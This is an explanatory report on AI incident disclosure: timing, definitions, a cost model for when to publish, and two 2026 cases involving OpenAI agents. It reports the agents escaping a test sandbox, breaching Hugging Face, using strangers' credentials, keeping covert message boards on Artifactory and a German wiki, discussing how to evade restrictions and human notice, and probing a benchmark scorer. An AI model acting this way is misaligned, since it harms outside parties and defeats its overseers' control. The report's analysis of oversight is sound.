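# When AI developers disclose serious model incidents, and who decides

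## What counts as disclosure, and when the clock starts

AI developers increasingly run their models as agents, which work through a task over many steps, browsing websites, writing code and operating other software with little supervision. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked it to do, and this affects a person or organisation outside the company. The developer, which often holds most of the records of what happened, has to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. In 2026 several developers had to make that decision repeatedly, with few rules and almost no precedent.

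The decision is hard because the developer knows so little at the start. The first sign may be an odd line in a log or a complaint from a stranger, and staff cannot yet tell whether the model was theirs, whether it did any damage, or whether it has stopped. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in those hours the laboratory has the fastest access to the technical evidence, but also strong commercial and political reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story. A statement on the first day may turn out to be wrong, but waiting until the sixtieth may be too late to help someone who could have changed a password.

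In this report, a *serious model incident* is an event in which a model's behaviour causes, or comes close to causing, significant harm or unauthorised access outside its intended task. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their own definition covers both events that caused harm and events that could have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) excludes near misses and includes only events that directly or indirectly cause harm.

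Three US agencies chose a different test in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The test does not require harm to an outsider, so an agent disabling its own monitoring inside a laboratory would qualify. Actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in material the agent reads, are excluded, even if a criminal tricks the agent into emptying a customer's account. Under the definition of a serious model incident given above, the emptied account clearly counts, but the disabled monitoring counts only if it nearly led to significant harm or unauthorised access.

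The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that broad definitions make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions leave each company to interpret its own duty.

### Three kinds of disclosure

People use the word "disclosure" for three different acts, and a developer can perform any one of them without the others.

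*Affected-party notification* is a direct message to the person or organisation whose systems, data or interests the model accessed or affected. It serves people who can still limit the damage by revoking credentials, checking their records or warning their customers. According to National Law Review's summary, the October guidance asks developers to notify even third parties whose systems an agent only passed through to reach its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the notified parties' incident responders.

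A *regulator report* goes to a public authority for oversight and may stay confidential. Wei and Heim point out that oversight has two conflicting aims, learning from accidents and holding someone responsible for them. A voluntary scheme will receive few candid accounts if it sends them to the same agency that issues fines. After reviewing nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, Wei and Heim concluded that systems designed for both aims are rare, and that a government wanting both may need two separate systems.

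*Public disclosure* is a statement that anyone can read. It serves those whom nobody would notify directly: other businesses running the same model, researchers, legislators, and victims whom the developer has not yet identified.

A company that says it "reported" an incident may have told the public nothing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Companies also sometimes post publicly before the affected organisation has heard anything. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, said in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* that protecting customers should be the baseline, which may mean reaching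 the people who use the software before going public. The US agencies put public sharing last of their ten practices, to take place where appropriate and "as early as feasible", in the words of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Under a March 2025 agreement, developers in the Frontier Model Forum also exchange information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum calls this information sharing and keeps it separate from incident reporting, because companies will share less if they fear triggering a legal duty. This exchange may prevent future incidents, but it does not inform victims, authorities or the public about incidents that have already happened.

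### From occurrence to full report

Seven dates mark the course of an incident. *Occurrence* is when the model acts. *Detection* is when somebody notices a problem, and *attribution* is when investigators establish whose model or system was responsible. *Awareness* is when the developer knows enough for a legal or internal deadline to start. *Notification* is when the affected party is told. The *first notice* is a short public statement made before the investigation is complete, and the *full report* comes later. The order can vary. A victim may detect an intrusion before the developer does, or publish a notice before attribution.

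Suppose a developer is testing a purchasing agent on a mock ordering system. The agent reaches a medical distributor's real ordering system and cancels several hundred orders.

| Date | What happens | Stage | Days until first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent cancels the orders | Occurrence | 10 |
| 4 March | Engineers find unexplained outgoing traffic | Detection | 7 |
| 8 March | They trace the traffic to their own model | Attribution | 3 |
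| 10 March, morning | They confirm that the orders were real, and the head of security declares a serious incident | Awareness | 1 |
| 10 March, evening | The developer telephones the distributor | Notification | 1 |
| 11 March | The developer publishes three sentences on its website | First notice | 0 |
| 20 April | The developer publishes its findings | Full report | n/a |

The developer can truthfully say that it disclosed the incident in one day, and the distributor that the public waited ten days. A researcher who counts only a full account as disclosure will record a delay of fifty days.

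Awareness is the easiest of these dates to move because the developer largely decides when it occurs. If the head of security had declared the incident on 4 March, based on the traffic alone, the same notice would have come seven days after awareness. Deadlines that run from awareness, like those in the European code, therefore give a company some reason to escalate slowly, unless the rule also states how much knowledge counts as awareness. Deadlines that run from occurrence have the opposite fault, because they include time when the developer did not know anything had happened.

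The time to disclosure can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted from when an incident occurred or from when it was detected. In July 2026 a model belonging to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip went undetected for 72 days, according to an executive of the security firm Mitiga writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Anthropic notified the department in early October, more than ten weeks after the tip was sent but only days after it was detected. Hoefer (2026) wrote in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the episode points to "at least three different clocks". OpenAI said it disclosed the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "the next day", as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure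 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), which raises the same question of when the count starts.

Late detection was already a known complaint. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which sets out the conclusions of a roundtable on AI governance, includes the heading "Incidents are detected too late." If the clock starts only when a developer discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring can discover incidents late and still have a perfect record of prompt disclosure.

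Between detection and the full report, a developer has four decisions to make. The first is who approves a statement, since the researchers who found the behaviour, the security team, the lawyers and the chief executive may each want a different text, or none. The second is how early to speak. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of causes will produce unreliable reports. A first notice eases that problem, as long as it claims no more than the developer knows. The third is how to handle the legal risk. Hoefer observes that a candid record of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The fourth is with whom to publish, since a testing contractor, a software supplier and a victim may each know part of the story and disagree on when to tell it.

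### Papers and system cards

Until 2026, developers normally reported model misbehaviour as scientific findings, in research papers and in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it and what it found. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," OpenAI wrote in September 2026, in a post that SiliconANGLE quoted. *Misalignment* is model behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits its developer intended.

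OpenAI's research on the coding agents it uses internally is a fairly typical example of the format. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the model, and none triggered an alert at the highest level.

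This works well for a finding about a model, which is a general claim that the model tends to do a certain thing under certain conditions. More data improves a finding, and usually no outsider is waiting for it, so a delay of a few months does little harm. But an event happens at a specific time and place, and often involves an outside party whose system may still be exposed. A total of 1,000 alerts helps a researcher estimate how often agents misbehave, but a company can't use it to find out whether one of those agents was on its server.

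System cards also come out at the wrong time for reporting incidents. Developers publish them when they release a model, but an agent may misbehave months earlier, during training, and the developer may never release that model.

In practice, little separates a finding from an event. If an agent probes the edges of its test environment and fails to get out, its developer has a finding, but the same conduct becomes an event if a gap in the network lets the agent out. Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, tries to separate "realized harm" from "demonstrated capability" in its *Agent Incident Registry*, arguing that a count mixing them is meaningless. OpenAI gave a similar reason for abandoning its earlier practice, saying that misalignment had begun to have "new types of real-world impact".

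In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a scheme that would require participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Axios reported in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) that the industry had no standard way to report such failures.

### The Manifold ledger

The best available figures on how developers disclose incidents come from Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI. As of 30 October 2026, its ledger listed 59 publicly reported incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, IT Brew reported. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14) and named the exact model and version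 in 12% (about seven).

Manifold sells AI security, so it gains when customers believe that agents are dangerous and their developers are secretive. That doesn't justify dismissing its numbers, but they need an explanation of method. IT Brew's account leaves out how Manifold dated a first action and what it accepted as a disclosure.

Manifold counts the 70 days from when an incident occurred, so the median combines time in which nobody had noticed anything with time in which a company knew and kept quiet. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the interval "might as well be two years", but the median doesn't show how much of it came from poor monitoring and how much from deliberate silence, which call for different remedies.

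The figures on content are easier to interpret. By Manifold's count, companies left 92% of the "core details" of an agent's setup, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions it works under) and reasoning settings, at least partly undisclosed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* had already noted that reporting processes that rely on public data miss sensitive material, including an agent's written reasoning, that would help explain why it acted as it did. Companies may have good reasons to withhold some of these details, which can help an attacker or expose a customer, but it is harder to see how those reasons apply to the name of the model.

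Other sources give different totals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes only cases where an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. The Mitiga executive says he has counted more than 80. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, records documented allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on each factual claim. None of these totals is an estimate of how many incidents have occurred.

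A ledger of public reports cannot include undisclosed incidents, and this affects the median as well as the total. With 59 cases, the median is the 30th shortest delay. If there were another 20 incidents that developers had not disclosed, the median over all 79 would be the 40th shortest, which can only be the same or longer. Recent cases also make the median too low, because an incident from September 2026 could enter the ledger by 30 October only if it was disclosed in less than about 60 days, and the slower ones are still missing. For the incidents that fit Manifold's definition, 70 days is therefore more likely too low than too high, though only the developers know by how much.

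## The Hugging Face breach, disclosed before the facts were settled

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach quickly compared with that 70-day median. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. Neither company had finished investigating when it published, and over the next five weeks both had to add to, narrow or correct their accounts.

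OpenAI explained the background in a technical report on 26 August. It had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it through Artifactory, a service from the software company JFrog that OpenAI hosted internally to supply software packages. The agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test.

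### Warning signs in May and June

The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another inside Artifactory, turning it into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. The same day, other agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But the agents had used strangers' credentials to gain unauthorised access to another company's platform, outside their task, so the episode was arguably a serious model incident in its own right. OpenAI gave its full account of the episode three months later.

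Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found signs of an administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service and told JFrog about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had internet access again.

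In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI said that the leaders handling the 5 July incident had not known about the message board or understood why the agents' messages mattered. Two groups of OpenAI staff had already seen the board, however.

By early July, several people at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened, but apparently nobody knew enough to call it an attack on an outside party. If a disclosure deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, the rule has to specify whose knowledge counts and whether the company is answerable for facts that one team failed to pass to another. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

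### A notice without a culprit

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had entered through its data-processing pipeline and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their recent account activity, and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

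None of that depended on who was responsible. A user could replace a token on 16 July without knowing whether the intruder was a criminal gang or an AI laboratory.

The weakest passage in Hugging Face's disclosure was its guess about which model had powered the agents. The company wrote that it did not know, but that it could have been either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had defeated or an openly downloadable model with no restrictions. Both possibilities were wrong, because the agents belonged to a developer testing its own models. The guess gave users nothing to act on, and Hugging Face could have left it out. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift towards AI-led hacking, a day before OpenAI explained that nobody had ordered the attack.

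### One day or ten

OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach almost by accident. On 17 July, after reading about the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. (The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, but the later technical report is probably the better source.) On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

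Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had also turned up an OpenAI hostname. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, told Hugging Face the same day, and published on 21 July. The companies might have made the connection three days sooner if they had compared technical evidence during their first contact on 17 July, provided Hugging Face had found the hostname by then.

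OpenAI's claim that it disclosed the breach "the next day" is accurate if the count starts on 20 July, but the same record supports several other ways to count the delay.

| The count starts when | Date | Days until OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team notices the message board and the internet access | about 26 May | about 56 |
| Responders link an alert to an ExploitGym run | 27 June | 24 |
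| OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 July | 16 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 10 |
| Hugging Face publishes its notice | 16 July | 5 |
| An alert exposes the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | 2 |
| OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 20 July | 1 |

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from 11 July. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, nine days after the intrusion began. The published record does not support the impression the headline could give, that OpenAI withheld the news for ten days. Most of the delay came from slow detection. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

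### What the companies had to revise

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test with reduced safeguards, and that they had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. It called these findings preliminary. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observed that OpenAI had supplied the part of the account that Hugging Face could not have known.

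Some details of OpenAI's disclosure were unclear. OpenAI blamed a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", a phrase that Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated. The phrase could easily suggest a product about to go on sale, and on 28 July OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The number of models was also unclear. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had mentioned two models out of "a combination of different models", which implied there were more, but the August report attributed the intrusion to two.

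OpenAI's explanation of the models' motive also changed. In July it wrote that they had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group, later reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for cheating. Establishing this meant working through over a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which nobody could have done by 21 July.

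Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, covering about 17,600 recovered actions. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the reconstruction's opening, which puts the activity inside Hugging Face's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that this figure was a correction. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including the time the agents spent on outside services before reaching Hugging Face.

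On 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had written about third parties. It clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test. Schneier (2026) quoted that passage in August in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Another correction concerned Modal, a cloud-computing service from which the agents had launched part of the attack. The agents had taken over a Modal customer's application, and Modal said that neither its own platform nor the isolation between customers had been compromised. The application was named after a related benchmark, CyberGym, but an unknown third party had deployed it. Dubach reports that in the same edit Hugging Face softened its language about answer keys, saying only that five customer datasets had names and files that suggested a connection with benchmark challenges and solutions.

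The corrections about third parties deserve more weight than the one about duration. An imprecise sentence could damage the reputations of Modal and the benchmark's maintainers, who had no control over what OpenAI and Hugging Face published or when.

| Statement | What held up | What it left open | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | AI agents ran the intrusion; no tampering found with public models | Whose agents; effects on customers | The guess about the type of model |
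| OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible, during a test with reduced safeguards | The number of agents; the message board; the warnings of May and June | The "pre-release" label; the theft of answers as the main motive |
| Hugging Face, 27 July | The detailed timeline and count of actions | What had gone wrong inside OpenAI | The duration; the roles of the benchmark's maintainers and Modal; the certainty about answer keys |

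The companies never had to withdraw a central claim. Hugging Face correctly reported that AI agents had broken in, and OpenAI that the agents were its own. The mistakes were in guesses, claims about motives and descriptions of other organisations, most of which could have waited.

OpenAI's first statement left out more than it got wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose the message board until its talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Three weeks later, the reviewers reported that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

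A true statement could also give readers too narrow a picture. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it added that an internal model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI said this model was distinct from Astra and that it did not intend to release it, so the July statement remains true. OpenAI may not have established by 28 July that the model had attacked its infrastructure.

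### The demand for detail

At a press round table on 23 July, Brockman avoided questions about the breach, saying that OpenAI was still investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported the next day that others in the industry wanted a fuller account, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review conducted with outside advisers. It said it would publish a technical report once the review was complete, but gave no date.

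In a quotation printed with OpenAI's first statement, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. By 25 July he was publicly calling for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

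Others objected to the tone of what OpenAI had already published. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the 21 July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had some grounds for this, since OpenAI put the word "partner" in the headline and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to its cyber-capable models. A company can reasonably warn defenders about what its models can now do, but promoting its products in the same text gives readers a reason to doubt the rest.

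The technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. OpenAI had promised to publish after the review, but it released a good deal of information earlier, in updates on 28 and 29 July and the Black Hat talk on 5 August. Hugging Face had published its reconstruction a week after learning who was responsible. Comparing the two is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had to account for agent activity going back to the spring, while Hugging Face had one intrusion to reconstruct. Still, the comparison shows that a company can publish a detailed account in stages and correct it later.

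### What the outside reviewers could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify how it had assembled their data and then to supply a more complete set. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Wijk and colleagues described as often unreliable.

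The reviewers answered seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. This period excluded the message boards of May and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after 13 July. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) listed other exclusions: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

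The review did not cover what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and early July, or when they first connected their agents with Hugging Face. The "next day" claim therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They also acknowledged worrying, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They said this had affected some judgement calls, but they stood by their findings.

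In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the work could not be called independent when OpenAI held editorial control and could decline to invite the reviewers next time. Another objected to the choice of dates and questions. A third pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the team return for more data when its first access proved insufficient.

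The narrow scope seems the more serious problem. If OpenAI had insisted on an unreasonable redaction, the reviewers could have signalled it in the statement at the top of their report. But they had no comparable way to investigate a question OpenAI had left off the list. Even so, the public learned the scale of the agents' collaboration from people who had examined the raw records, and OpenAI had to publish its own account the same day.

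### Choosing the day to publish

Hugging Face published its notice within three days of stopping the attack and left the culprit's name out. A simple model shows why that can be the right choice. Suppose that a company can publish a claim on day *t* of its investigation, and that the expected cost of doing so is

C(t) = d·t + E·p·e^(−kt)

Here *d* is the harm done by each day of silence, for instance to users who would have changed a password if they had known. *E* is the harm done by publishing something false, *p* is the chance that the claim is false on day 0, and *k* is the rate at which investigation reduces that chance. The first term grows with each day of waiting, and the second shrinks.

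The company should publish when one more day of silence would cost exactly as much as it saves in avoided error. The derivative of the cost is d − k·E·p·e^(−kt), and setting it to zero gives

t* = ln(k·E·p / d) / k

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. If k·E·p is no larger than *d*, waiting has no net benefit and the company should publish at once.

These numbers are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units. Let d = 2, p = 0.5 and k = 0.3 per day. Wrongly claiming that an intrusion occurred does fairly little harm, so let E = 20. The best day to make that claim is then ln(1.5)/0.3, or about 1.4. Falsely accusing someone of the intrusion does much more harm, so let E = 100. The best day to name a culprit is then ln(7.5)/0.3, or about 6.7. On those days, the first claim still has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and the accusation has a one-in-fifteen chance.

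| Day of publication | Cost of reporting the intrusion | Cost of naming the culprit | Cost of publishing both that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 1.4 | 9.4 | 35.7 | 45.0 |
| 5.0 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 33.4 |
| 6.7 | 14.7 | 20.1 | 34.8 |

A company that makes a single complete statement does best to publish it on day 5, at a total cost of 33.4. If it instead reports the intrusion on day 1.4 and names the culprit on day 6.7, the total falls to 29.5. In this model, separating the claims never raises the total, because the company can choose the best day for each claim, including the same day for both. This is the argument for *staged disclosure*, in which a company publishes each claim once the evidence for it is good enough, and adds dated updates and corrections.

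The invented numbers probably understate the advantage, because they use the same daily harm from silence, *d*, for both claims. Users need to hear about an intrusion quickly, but most can protect themselves without knowing who did it. If *d* falls from 2 to 0.5 for naming the culprit, the best day to name them moves from 6.7 to about 11.3.

### Where the model falls short

The model assumes that uncertainty falls gradually. At Hugging Face it fell all at once on 20 July, when the two companies compared credentials. An early notice may also bring in information. OpenAI got in touch the day after Hugging Face published, and by 20 July its staff had a public incident to compare with their findings. The notice wasn't the only reason for the contact, since OpenAI needed to warn Hugging Face about the stolen credentials anyway. But if publishing speeds up an investigation even a little, the best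 day to publish is earlier than the formula gives.

People who read a false claim may never see the correction. OpenAI put dated updates above its original statement, which it left unchanged. Hugging Face also revised its account openly, and Dubach argues that the real failure would have been to change the claims silently. Revising openly is sensible, but it mostly helps people who visit the page. Someone who read the phrase "pre-release model" in a news story on 21 July would have had to go back a week later to find the clarification. Later reports can also add mistakes. The Washington Examiner reported that the attack on Hugging Face took place over six days, apparently confusing it with the period that the reviewers had studied. If few readers see corrections, *E* is larger than it looks. With k = 0.3, each doubling of *E* adds about 2.3 days to the best waiting time.

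A precise description of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker, and further investigation does not reduce that risk, so the sensible date to publish it depends on when a fix is ready. Hugging Face described how the agents had got in only after it had closed those routes. On 21 July OpenAI withheld the name of the software through which its agents had escaped, because the supplier was still working on a patch. It named the software, Artifactory, on 28 July. By then, JFrog had published release notes for a new version, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that they listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

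The easiest way to abuse the model is to exaggerate *E*. A company that wants to wait can claim that any mistake would be disastrous, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. But the formula limits how much delay this can justify. Raising *E* tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, adds less than eight days when *k* = 0.3. The company could also claim that its investigation is slow, but this can justify only a limited delay, because there is little reason to wait when investigators learn little each day. With *E* at 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is never longer than about nine days, whatever the value of *k*. Justifying a delay of 36 days, the interval between OpenAI's first statement and its full report, would require an *E* of at least about 390, nearly twenty times the figure used for reporting an intrusion.

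Users, customers and other potential victims bear most of the harm from silence, while the company that publishes fears the embarrassment and legal exposure of being wrong. If the company counts only its own losses, *d* falls towards zero and the best day to publish gets later indefinitely. It therefore matters a great deal who inside the company sets the date. In its August report, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides on matters such as pausing work, containing an incident and notifying affected parties, but it did not include public statements among its examples.

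## The German wiki incident, which OpenAI chose not to publish

On 21 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco opened a little-used German wiki that the company's agents had been filling with messages. The messages stopped the next day. OpenAI first mentioned the wiki publicly on 5 September, a day after Reuters reported on it, and said it had regarded the episode as a research matter much like others it had already described.

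### Six weeks on DSEwiki

DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anybody can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May while working on timed web-research tasks, and used its pages to pass each other answers and links. They also discussed how to get round OpenAI's restrictions and avoid human attention.

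Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

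Four outside researchers reconstructed the incident: Sydney Von Arx (who runs the AI-safety non-profit Nightingale), Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face breach, they searched the open web for other stray agents. They asked a language model which kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, checked each kind with a script, and found DSEwiki in late August. The moderator's clean-up had left the wiki's edit history intact, so they could rebuild the deleted pages.

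The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half of the roughly 3,700 usernames referred to the company, but anyone can choose such a username. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many others. The visits from OpenAI's network are better evidence, because the editing stopped so soon afterwards. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, but this did not establish what its staff had understood in June.

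Published counts of the activity vary. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages, all on DSEwiki. According to SiliconANGLE, the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki and roughly 18,000 including other sites, such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia, so Ars Technica seems to have attributed the overall total to one wiki. Reuters' figure is consistent with 17,000, but it may come from a narrower count.

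### What Congress had asked

On 10 August, before any of this was public, a group of House members sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 23 numbered questions. The letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published, was mainly about Hugging Face, but three of the questions went further:

- whether OpenAI had seen agents trying to cheat in other tests;
- how often in the past year an internal agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public;
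- whether agents had affected other companies "in similar ways", for example by breaching internal systems.

A complete answer to the first two questions would have included the wiki incident. OpenAI could reasonably have left it out of its answer to the third, since DSEwiki is a hobbyists' site and the agents were not breaking into a company's internal systems.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed the unanswered questions, including the one about boundaries. He noted that a footnote acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The footnote may refer to the wiki or to the May message board inside Artifactory, which OpenAI had described only five days earlier. It fits both equally well, so no member of Congress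 could have learned about DSEwiki from it.

A New York Times opinion piece by a former OpenAI safety employee, reprinted by DT Next, claims that OpenAI kept the incident from 31 members of Congress who had asked. The number seems to be wrong. The letter has 29 signatures, and *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) gives the same total, Casar and 28 others. The rest of the claim is better supported, because the members did ask a question that covered the wiki, and OpenAI replied without naming it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one signatory, Pat Ryan, wrote on X that OpenAI had refused to answer, but Casar's account of a partial answer is more accurate.

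Whether OpenAI deliberately withheld the incident depends on whether the people who drafted the reply knew about it.

### Who knew, and who objected

Reuters reported on 4 September, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visits to the wiki suggest that somebody at the company knew by 21 June, almost eleven weeks before the report. Both accounts can be true, since staff may have stopped the agents in June without telling senior people. Two groups at OpenAI had similarly seen the Artifactory message board before the leaders of the July response heard of it. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a letter asking when it learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it had not disclosed this.

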